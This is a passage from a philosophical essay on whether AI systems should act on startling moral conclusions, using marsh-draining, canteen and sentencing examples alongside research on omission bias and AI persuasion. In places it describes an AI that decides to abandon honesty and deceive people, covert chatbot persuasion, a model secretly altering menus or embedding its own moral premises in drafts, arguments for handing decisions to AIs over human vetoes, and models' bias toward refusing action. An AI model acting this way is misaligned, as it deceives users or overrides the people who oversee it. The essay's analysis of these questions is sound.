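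Extinction is different because no amount of agreement would bring the frog back. Sunstein thinks two ideas lie behind people's concern about irreversible harm, and extinction best fits the idea that some losses are qualitatively distinctive. Money or another species doesn't make up for losing this one, even if its value isn't infinite. Such a loss is harder to fit into the formula, where H and c must be on the same scale. An agency can still decide how much delay it would accept to save the frog, but it shouldn't treat that figure as compensation for losing it.

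### Philosophical mistakes with permanent consequences

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, such as whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, and life goes on. These mistakes can do harm, but he argues that they do existential harm only if they lead humanity "more permanently, down the wrong path".

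Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Very capable AI systems will be able to predict and influence how people react to almost anything they write, and philosophers have no good account of where acceptable influence ends. A system often couldn't resolve its doubts by asking. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. The system might also foresee that the answer would depend on how it phrased the question, so asking would itself raise the problem of manipulation.

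Similar problems may arise over honesty. Carlsmith also mentions early decisions about settling space and governing the world once AI is very powerful, which could cause such problems if wrong answers are locked in or go uncorrected for long enough. A mistaken approach to decision theory, the study of rational choice, could also have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations.

Manipulation is especially dangerous because it can destroy the option value of waiting. If a government adopts a bad rule for settling space, its citizens can still see that the rule is bad and campaign against it. People whom AI systems have systematically manipulated may not be able to tell that something is wrong, and another ten years of thinking wouldn't help. The test users preferred the flattering version of ChatGPT, which is a mild example of how people's approval can fail as a check. Carlsmith also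 imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that the commitment is misguided or outweighed, and begins deceiving people. By acting on that revisionary conclusion, the AI would make its own mistake harder to find.

Carlsmith's standard is much stricter than irreversibility. Wiping out a frog species is permanent but doesn't meet the standard, because it doesn't put civilisation on the wrong path. An agency would still have good reason to wait before doing it. The standard identifies the cases where waiting matters most. If H were 10,000 and the loss from delay were 2, the threshold for acting now would be about 0.9998, and it is hard to imagine a contested moral argument that deserves that much confidence.

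Carlsmith recommends a kind of waiting for some of these questions. Developers would first build AI systems that reliably stay under human control, use them for work that doesn't depend on delicate philosophical judgments, and then get their help with questions that do. Decisions about space might be able to wait for this, but Carlsmith worries that questions about manipulation can't, because people will be talking to these systems in the meantime.

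### When every choice carries a risk

A simpler policy would forbid a model from taking any step that might do serious harm. This resembles the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties and laws include in some form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions, such as the rule that governments shouldn't postpone cost-effective precautions merely because the science is uncertain. He rejects a strong version, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

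Nuclear power could cause a catastrophe, so the strong principle seems to forbid it. But a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle forbids going without nuclear power as well. Sunstein thinks people miss the conflict because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and many assume nature is benign. Someone who assumes this will see the danger in draining a marsh but not in leaving it alone. The wetland argument disputes that assumption in the case of frogs.

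The same difficulty arises over whether some AI systems are sentient. If people wrongly assume that these systems are not sentient, they could cause suffering on an industrial scale. If people wrongly assume that they are, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) argues, they will protect machines with resources that could have gone to beings that can suffer. Advice to be careful doesn't settle which mistake to avoid.

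Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle can be applied only after someone specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Steel's proportionality requirement excludes any version that would recommend against its own precaution, and favours cheaper precautions. "Do nothing that could plausibly wipe out a species" passes in the wetland case, because it forbids draining the frog's marsh and allows leaving it alone. "Do nothing that could plausibly allow great suffering" may forbid both, so the agency can't use it.

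This answers the charge of incoherence, but someone still has to choose which harm to guard against. An agency that guards against extinction but not suffering has already taken a side in the dispute about wild animals.

The better reply comes from Sunstein's own later work. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that regulators who face irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for the option of preventing it later. This principle doesn't forbid everything, because the option can be too expensive. In the wetland case, with a delay cost of 2, the option is worth buying at 70 percent confidence but not at 95 percent.

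Keeping options open sometimes requires action. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence before cutting emissions may be taking the less reversible course. Sunstein calls the strategy of cutting emissions before the evidence improves "act, then learn".

A revisionary moral conclusion can call for the same approach. Suppose an agency is about to pave over the only habitat of a rare beetle, and a model finds a serious argument that insects matter far more than most people believe. Postponing the work for a year would lose 1 unit if the argument is wrong and save 20 if it is right, so the model should recommend postponement if the probability that the argument is right exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05. Justifying draining a marsh would require far more confidence in the argument.

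## The harm done by not acting on a correct conclusion

An agency that paved over the beetle's habitat would only be doing what agencies normally do. If insects matter far more than most people believe, the normal practice is the harmful one, and a model that went along with it at 1,000 agencies would be wrong at all of them. The symmetry objection to special caution starts from cases like this:

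1. Some present practice may be gravely wrong.
2. A deployed system that keeps to that practice everywhere does large, correlated harm, some of it irreversible.
3. Scale and stakes count equally whether the mistake is changing a practice or keeping it.
4. So scale and stakes give no reason to favour present practice.

The second premise could be true of a model that orders food for 1,000 school canteens, each of which uses 100 chickens a week. If raising chickens for food is gravely wrong, the model's orders pay for more than 5 million wrongful deaths a year, and no later change of policy will help the chickens already dead. If each canteen had its own human buyer, most would have placed the same orders, but perhaps 50 would have stopped buying chicken after reading Peter Singer. Replacing those 50 with the model would add 260,000 deaths a year and remove the people who might have persuaded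 the other buyers.

The third premise fits the formula for the action threshold, because B already includes the harm of wrongly failing to act. For one model deciding about 1,000 marshes, the threshold reached 0.92 only because lowering the water would cause a further loss of 10,000 units if the conclusion was wrong. Suppose the further loss comes instead from leaving the marshes alone when the conclusion is right, perhaps because a frog disease then spreads. Acting would then gain 11,000 units if the conclusion is right and lose 1,000 if it is wrong, so the threshold falls to about 0.08.

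The objection is therefore right that scale and stakes alone do not justify a default in favour of present practice. Such a default must rest on some other difference between changing a practice and keeping it.

### How likely it is that something is gravely wrong

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that every society, including the modern West, is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which much of society shares responsibility. The argument is addressed to people who think that a whole society can be mistaken about morality.

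History gives one reason to expect a catastrophe. Nearly every past society practised cruel discrimination, unnecessary war or torture, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

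The other reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in each of 15 independent claims that some practice of their society, such as its treatment of prisoners or its response to world poverty, is not catastrophic. The chance that all 15 claims are true is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so at least one is more likely than not to be false. If no two of the possible catastrophes could occur together, the chance of one occurring would be 15 times 5 percent, or 75 percent. Some of them do exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

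These arguments make it likely that something is wrong, but not that any particular revision is right. At 5 percent confidence in each revision, a model that overturned all 15 practices would be mistaken about 14 of them on average. Overturning a single practice is worthwhile only if the good done by a correct revision would be more than 19 times the harm done by a mistaken one.

Williams concludes from this that society should, rather than overturn its practices, make faster intellectual progress so that it finds its mistake sooner, and stay flexible enough to correct it. Williams thinks this deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war. Williams argues that guarding against each possible catastrophe separately would take a lot of resources, and would often be impossible where there are dangers on both sides. Williams also rejects having people affect the world as little as possible, because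 they would learn nothing and would still fail anyone they had a duty to help.

Flexibility includes keeping laws easy to change. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, but the states did not ratify it. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

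This gives a deployed AI system strong reason to look for moral mistakes and help people understand them. A model that refused to examine the case against eating chicken could prolong a catastrophe even if it was right not to change the menus.

### Mistaken human values

Developers usually try to make an AI system act on human values or preferences. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what would follow if those values were badly mistaken. Their worry comes from evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection favoured values that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. This origin casts doubt on the values, much as status quo rationalization casts doubt on the belief about milk.

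If such an argument shows that human values are deeply wrong, then a system that successfully follows them can be expected to cause a moral catastrophe. Dale and Saad add that this catastrophe might be no worse than the one people already cause by acting on the same values. Developers could try to avoid it by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. But choosing this instruction is itself a value judgment, so the most ambitious debunking arguments would undermine it too. A narrower argument, such as one that debunks only people's preference for their own species, leaves them other moral beliefs they can use to correct that preference.

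Dale and Saad recommend that developers err towards AI systems that change their values too little in response to debunking arguments. They argue that responding wrongly to such an argument could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make an otherwise dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can eventually recover from lesser mistakes but must avoid adopting goals that would destroy that future.

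They propose a parliament of AIs with very different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. An argument that misleads one member will probably fail to persuade another, so the parliament should fall into what they call "correctable inaction". To test this, they suggest giving the members fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an origin that undermines it. The members would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person, whom they believe to be real, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If they all voted in favour, the design would have failed.

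Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach assumes action is riskier than temporary inaction, which is false in combat or highway driving. It also assumes that someone will correct the inaction. If the system's overseers share its mistaken values, they may see nothing to correct. The case for changing too little is therefore strongest when a wrong change could end civilisation, and weaker when the system and its overseers make the same mistake.

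### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments carefully and sometimes change their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

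The essay gives three reasons to expect AIs to make better decisions than people. Developers could in principle make them far more virtuous than evolution made humans. They will also be more intelligent, and they will be able to keep up when technology changes too fast for human decision-makers.

The AIs should revise their values because a future guided by the wrong ones might lose almost everything worth having. For example, totalists judge a population by its total well-being, while critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its well-being is above a certain level. A universe full of barely happy people might be close to ideal on the first view and bad on the second. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that one with no moral direction would have less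 than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These guesses make keeping present values look almost as bad as a disaster.

The essay argues that taking advice from wise AIs while keeping the final say would not be enough. It compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People accept the corrections they mind least, so the errors they are most reluctant to give up will remain. If superintelligent AIs reported that wild animals' suffering was enormously important, most people would probably ignore them.

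The comparison assumes that people can tell who is better at ethics, as they can in chess by looking at who wins. Bentham's Bulldog therefore sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from methods that reveal their motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** the AIs want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds in response to evidence.
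- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more capable than people before they receive most of them.
- **Testing:** they have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

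With these conditions, Bentham's Bulldog grants most of what a cautious person would ask for today. The essay says current AIs lack stable preferences, so it wouldn't let the land-management model drain anything on its own judgment. Under the testing condition, people would learn from small decisions before risking large ones. If handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally want a legal process for humans to take back control. The essay also suggests governments might require leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan, which resembles Dale and Saad's parliament.

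The essay does not accept that present practice should be the permanent default. Its conditions apply to the decision-maker, and once an AI has met them, a startling conclusion needs no more support than any other. The essay also notes that human control carries a risk of lock-in, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. It expresses caution about short-term measures against handoff because they make it less likely that handoff will ever happen.

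Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest condition to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers may mark an AI down for disagreeing with them about the wetland argument, whether they find it absurd or convincing. Success in running a company would not show that an AI is good at philosophy, because a company can prosper under managers with terrible values.

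### Differences between changing a practice and keeping it

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people have to leave another person to die. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most people approve only of the first rescue.

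If doing a harm is three times as bad as allowing an equal one, the original threshold for draining a marsh rises from 0.67 to 60/70, or about 0.86. The model does seem to be merely allowing harm if it leaves the marshes alone, since nature causes the suffering there. In the canteens, however, the model places the orders. If buying chicken is wrong, the model is taking part in the harm, and the distinction gives it a reason to stop. It could decline to order chicken and tell the school why, which would be less drastic than secretly changing the menu. The distinction also applies to human buyers and landowners, so it doesn't justify a higher threshold for AI in particular.

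A practice can also be changed in more than one way. Suppose a model that advises on criminal sentences estimates a 40 percent chance that they are about right, a 30 percent chance that they are too long and a 30 percent chance that they are too short. Present practice is probably wrong, but it is more likely to be right than either change. This is a good reason not to move directly from Williams's argument to a particular reform.

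Existing practices have usually had more testing than new ones, so their side effects are better known. But a practice can keep a society running for centuries while treating its victims appallingly, as slavery did. Some departures from existing practice have also had plenty of testing. Millions of people already live without meat, so a canteen that stopped serving chicken would risk far fewer unforeseen side effects than an agency that drained all its marshes.

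Another reply is that other people can still correct a harm that the system leaves in place, though the harm continues until they do. This reply holds only if someone else is likely to notice the problem and be willing to fix it. If voters, officials and journalists all consult the same model, they may overlook the same harms it does. A model that keeps ordering chicken while playing down the argument against doing so would also make correction less likely.

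### The unilateralist's curse

Even if wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act would do equal harm, there is still a reason for restraint. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens if even one member thinks it worthwhile. The group therefore acts too often, because the decision falls to the member who most overestimates the benefits. In one of their examples, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach, and any player can spoil it by telling the coach.

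Suppose ten agencies use different models, and each can drain the same marsh by opening a sluice. If draining the marsh is wrong, each model has an independent 10 percent chance of concluding that it is right to do so. If each agency acts on its own model's conclusion, the chance that at least one opens its sluice is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If at least six models had to agree, the chance would be about 0.015 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that agents in this position should act less readily than their own judgment recommends, for example by deferring to the group's view.

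The curse depends on how agents' judgments differ, so ten identical copies that always reached the same verdict would have only a 10 percent chance of wrongly draining the marsh. But copies of a model have different conversations, so they don't always reach the same verdict. If a bad argument has a one-in-a-million chance of persuading a copy in any one conversation, it has about a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one copy in a million independent conversations. A widely used system therefore has a special reason not to let one copy take a drastic step alone, and that reason would hold even if present practice had no moral advantage.

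The same arithmetic is a reason to avoid vetoes. If draining is right and each of ten models has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, a unanimity rule will block it 65 percent of the time. Dale and Saad's parliament would have this problem if it required consensus. The curse therefore supports pooling judgments, and majority rule does that while protecting the status quo less than unanimity does.

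### Reversing the proposal

*The Reversal Test* (Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. Someone who thinks increasing something would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is best, or at least why moving away from it isn't worthwhile.

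A model that opposes draining marshes should therefore consider whether creating more of them would be better. If it thinks so, its view is consistent. If it opposes both draining and creating marshes, it has to explain why the right amount happens to be what the drainage schemes of the past two centuries left.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal. In a version for the marshes, heavy rain is about to make a marsh grow, so an agency opens a drain to keep it at its present size. The rain later returns to normal, and the marsh will shrink by half unless someone closes the drain. A model that valued the original size should recommend closing the drain. If the model recommends leaving it open, it probably objected to draining the marsh originally only because draining required action.

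The test mainly rules out favouring a practice just because it already exists, so some replies to the symmetry objection survive it. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a transition can justify keeping things as they are, so a model can pass by explaining that large changes to a marsh have unpredictable effects. That explanation supports a small trial more than a permanent refusal. The distinction between doing and allowing harm also survives, because the test concerns how good an outcome is, not who causes it.

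### A bias towards inaction

Some language models already seem to prefer harm that results from inaction to equal harm that results from action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of this preference, known as omission bias. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

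The cooperation problems pitted self-interest against helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could change their advice.

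The last study suggests that these biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Llama 3.1 showed them after that training but not before it. As Maier told Dolan, efforts to produce what the company and its users considered good behaviour had introduced the biases.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. A friend will kill it to end its suffering only if the driver asks in the first version, and unless the driver objects in the second. A model that recommends inaction both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it can't be basing its choice on what is best for the deer.

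| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

The bias varies greatly between models, and in the three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had less of it. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action instead. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show whether the newer models are more biased than humans. They also required a yes or no answer, whereas a deployed system could ask for more information.

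The bias was stronger on contested questions. Lee and colleagues chose their 218 dilemmas because AI personas representing five ethical theories disagreed about them. Eight models recommended inaction in both versions about 30 percent of the time on these dilemmas, compared with about 12 percent on the ones left out. Revisionary conclusions are contested almost by definition, so a model may be most likely to favour inaction for no good reason when considering them.

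A raised threshold could make this worse. If developers decide that the harm of acting wrongly should count double, the threshold in the original marsh case rises from 0.67 to 0.8. But if the model's bias already doubles the weight of that harm, an instruction to double it makes it count four times, and the threshold becomes about 0.89. The model would then leave the marsh alone at a confidence of 0.85, although its developers wanted it to act at anything above 0.8.

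Developers would need to measure the bias before correcting for it, and simple remedies can overshoot. When Lee and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to think step by step, the rate at which it recommended inaction in both versions fell from 55 to 9.6 percent, but the rate at which it recommended action in both rose from 0.9 to 23.4 percent. Telling it to argue against its first answer raised the rate of inaction in both versions to 81.2 percent.

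Paired questions can distinguish a justified threshold for acting from a bias toward inaction. Suppose a contractor will drain a marsh on Friday unless the model cancels the job. A model that is cautious because draining may do irreversible harm should cancel the job, while a model that merely prefers inaction will let the contractor go ahead.

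## Whether discussion with millions of people is still only discussion

The usual reason for letting AI systems reason about and discuss revisionary conclusions as freely as philosophers do is that somebody else decides whether to act on them. A model that only talks about the wetland argument, for example, doesn't open a sluice or cancel a contract. But a popular model talks with more people in a day than most philosophers reach in a lifetime, and some of those people will act on what they hear.

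Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". He added that even opinions lose their immunity when expressing them amounts to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". He would therefore protect a newspaper that criticizes corn dealers, but not a speaker who does so to a mob outside a corn dealer's house.

The difference is whether listeners can act before anyone replies. Audience size doesn't explain it, since a newspaper has far more readers than a mob has members. By this test, a model that explains the wetland argument to a million curious people is like the newspaper, while one that explains it to a crew waiting at the sluice is closer to the speaker outside the house.

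Mill was discussing what society may punish, and an AI model may have no right to free speech. But his argument depends mainly on what the audience loses. Whether the speaker is a person or a machine, silencing a true opinion denies people the chance to correct an error, and silencing a false one denies them a clearer understanding of why it is false.

Mill also held that people are justified in acting on an opinion only if everyone has been free to contradict it. A newspaper's readers can buy a rival paper, but someone alone with a model hears no opposition unless they argue back, and people seem to argue less with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to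 a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described AI as having either no real opinion or a fixed one, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), based a similar distinction on the speaker's role. People make "public" use of their reason when they address the reading public as scholars, and Kant held that this use must always be free. They make "private" use of it in a post entrusted to them, where it may be narrowly restricted. An army officer on duty therefore has to obey orders but may publish an article criticising them. Kant justified the restriction by arguing that some of a community's affairs need "a certain mechanism", which would break down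 if everyone in it stopped to debate.

Kant's distinction fits the land-management model when the model works for an agency, because it then holds a post and should follow the agency's policy, even if it would tell a student that the policy is probably wrong. But its conversation with the student isn't quite public in Kant's sense. Critics can read and answer a scholar's published text, but they can't see a model's millions of separate conversations, so a bad argument could persuade many people before anyone replied to it. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing the model's typical answers to contested moral questions.

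### How much conversation changes people's views

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot's moral outlook influences its users. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on total well-being. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and gave their own verdict on each. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so the two theories conflict, while in the other half it wouldn't, so both theories reject it. By comparing answers across the two halves, the researchers could score each person's attraction to rules separately from their attraction to good results.

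The first experiment had 124 participants, who also answered the dilemmas alone a week before the conversations and two weeks after them. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontology score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. Both increases were about one standard deviation of the starting scores, and roughly three-quarters of the change remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had absorbed the principles. But the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their verdicts.

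The second experiment provides better evidence of a wider effect. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and restrictions on guns. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot, by making people more attracted to rules, lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The reductions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about results still disagree about what the results will be. These estimates assume that the change in moral outlook caused the change in policy ratings. If it did, the deontological chatbot moved people towards the status quo.

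Neither chatbot competed with a human, but AI models did in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Elite debaters, four of them world champions, changed people's agreement with British policy proposals by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI models changed it by about 13 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

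The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

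People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they instructed it to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

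Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it usually said little. But people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more of these arguments and were no more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the result. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing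 to keep using it.

The 21 points probably overstate the lasting effect of open argument, since Velez and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards. If the effect faded as much as it did in the contests with debaters, only about 3 points would remain after several months. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

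Even so, small effects can matter when one system has a very large audience. If a model permanently persuaded 1 percent of 100 million users of a mistaken conclusion about animals, a million more people would hold it. A successful philosophy book might persuade as many people, but it competes for readers with many others that argue for different conclusions.

### From private reasoning to a drainage order

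Several steps separate thinking about the wetland argument from draining a marsh. With each step, the model's output becomes more like an action, and other people have less left to decide.

| Step | In the wetland case | Feature of action that appears |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning privately | The model works through the argument and gives it a 60 percent chance of being right | None |
| Laying out the argument | It explains the premises and objections to anyone who asks | Large scale |
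| Endorsing the conclusion | It tells people that the argument is probably right | Correlated errors, if the verdict is wrong |
| Advising action | It recommends that an agency drain a particular marsh | A specific harm, perhaps irreversible |
| Drafting the policy | It writes the drainage order for a director to sign | Choices that nobody else may check |

An AI system's private reasoning doesn't need stronger grounds than a philosopher's, because a calculation nobody reads doesn't affect any people or animals. Explaining the argument to others doesn't need stronger grounds either. A philosophy teacher can explain an argument well while thinking it has only a 10 percent chance of being right, and so can a model. But a model with a large audience needs to be more careful about how it presents the argument, because if it habitually leaves out the best objection, everyone who asks it will miss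 that objection, whereas a teacher who forgets it affects only one class.

When a model endorses a conclusion, it adds the weight of its own opinion. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that a recommendation influenced people facing a moral dilemma whether or not it came with an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, reports that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as human social pressure did, while unexplained ones had less influence. Both results suggest that people may give some weight to a model's verdict, and a model used by 1,000 agencies would give them all the same verdict.

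A model can limit this effect by reporting a probability, as Jeffrey asked scientists to do, along with the best objection. A report of 60 percent confidence is correct if the evidence supports 60 percent, however startling the conclusion, so it doesn't have to meet a revision threshold.

Advice does have to clear a threshold, because it is meant to produce an action. It might seem that the threshold should be lower than for acting directly, since people often ignore advice. Suppose an agency follows the model's advice with probability r if the advice is right and probability w if it is wrong. On average, advising the agency to drain its marsh gains prB and loses (1 − p)wH, so the advice is worth giving only if

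p > wH/(wH + rB)

With H = 20 and B = 10, the threshold stays at 0.67 if an agency follows one piece of advice in ten, whether it is right or wrong, because ignoring the rest reduces the harm and the good by the same proportion. The threshold falls only if the agency rejects bad advice more often than good advice. If it follows good advice half the time and bad advice one time in ten, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29.

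Discussion is therefore safer than action to the extent that listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones. In the contests with debaters, however, people found false claims as convincing as true ones during a 14-minute chat. An agency with an ecologist and a month to check the claims should do better, although an ecologist has no special skill at judging moral premises.

If a model is 30 percent confident in an argument for draining a marsh, a threshold of 0.29 supports sending the argument to the agency's staff, telling them that it is probably wrong, and asking them to check it. The threshold doesn't allow the model to recommend draining the marsh, because that would mislead the agency about what the model thinks.

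How often agencies follow the model's advice matters more when wrongly altering too many marshes causes a further loss. In the earlier case, lowering the water in a marsh did 1 unit of good or harm, and the region lost a further 10,000 units if more than half of its 1,000 marshes were wrongly altered. If 30 percent of agencies follow the advice, they alter about 300 marshes, the further loss is practically impossible, and the threshold is 0.5. If 60 percent follow it, the region gains 600 units if the model is right and loses 10,600 if it is wrong, so the threshold is about 0.95. A trusted adviser to all 1,000 agencies therefore needs grounds as strong as those needed by a system that opens the sluices itself.

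Advice also works differently from argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions. Conversations with the models raised signing rates by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Helping people plan how they would act, or asking for small commitments before larger ones, worked better. A model could avoid those techniques and still explain in full the case for draining wetlands.

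Drafting is the closest step to action. A director must still sign the drainage order, but the order may depend on hundreds of choices that the director never examines. For example, the model might rank marshes with a formula that counts the existence of each young frog as a harm. The revisionary premise would then be one number in a spreadsheet, and the director might approve it without knowing that there was a moral question. A model that puts its own moral conclusion into a draft needs the same grounds as one that acts on that conclusion, and it should point out the premise. If the agency has already accepted the wetland argument and asks for an order based on it, the moral judgment is the agency's, though the model may still have reasons to refuse.

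These steps don't cover a model that brings up its conclusion covertly. A model that worked frogs' suffering into conversations about garden ponds, while pretending to give ordinary advice, would be trying to change people's behaviour without their knowledge. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting round that process by deceiving them. Velez and colleagues found a small effect, which suggests that the covert approach usually wouldn't achieve much, but it would stop listeners from scrutinising the model's conclusion, and that scrutiny is what makes discussion safer than action.

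Changes of opinion are usually easier to reverse than changes to a marsh. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models could make people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but that later corrections undid the effect. Telling the models to use only accurate information also made them much less effective at promoting the theories. These findings are reassuring about false factual claims but less so about moral mistakes, because there may be no agreed answer to offer as a correction, and by the time there is one, the listener may already have acted on the mistake and drained the marsh.

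### What people lose when a model stays silent

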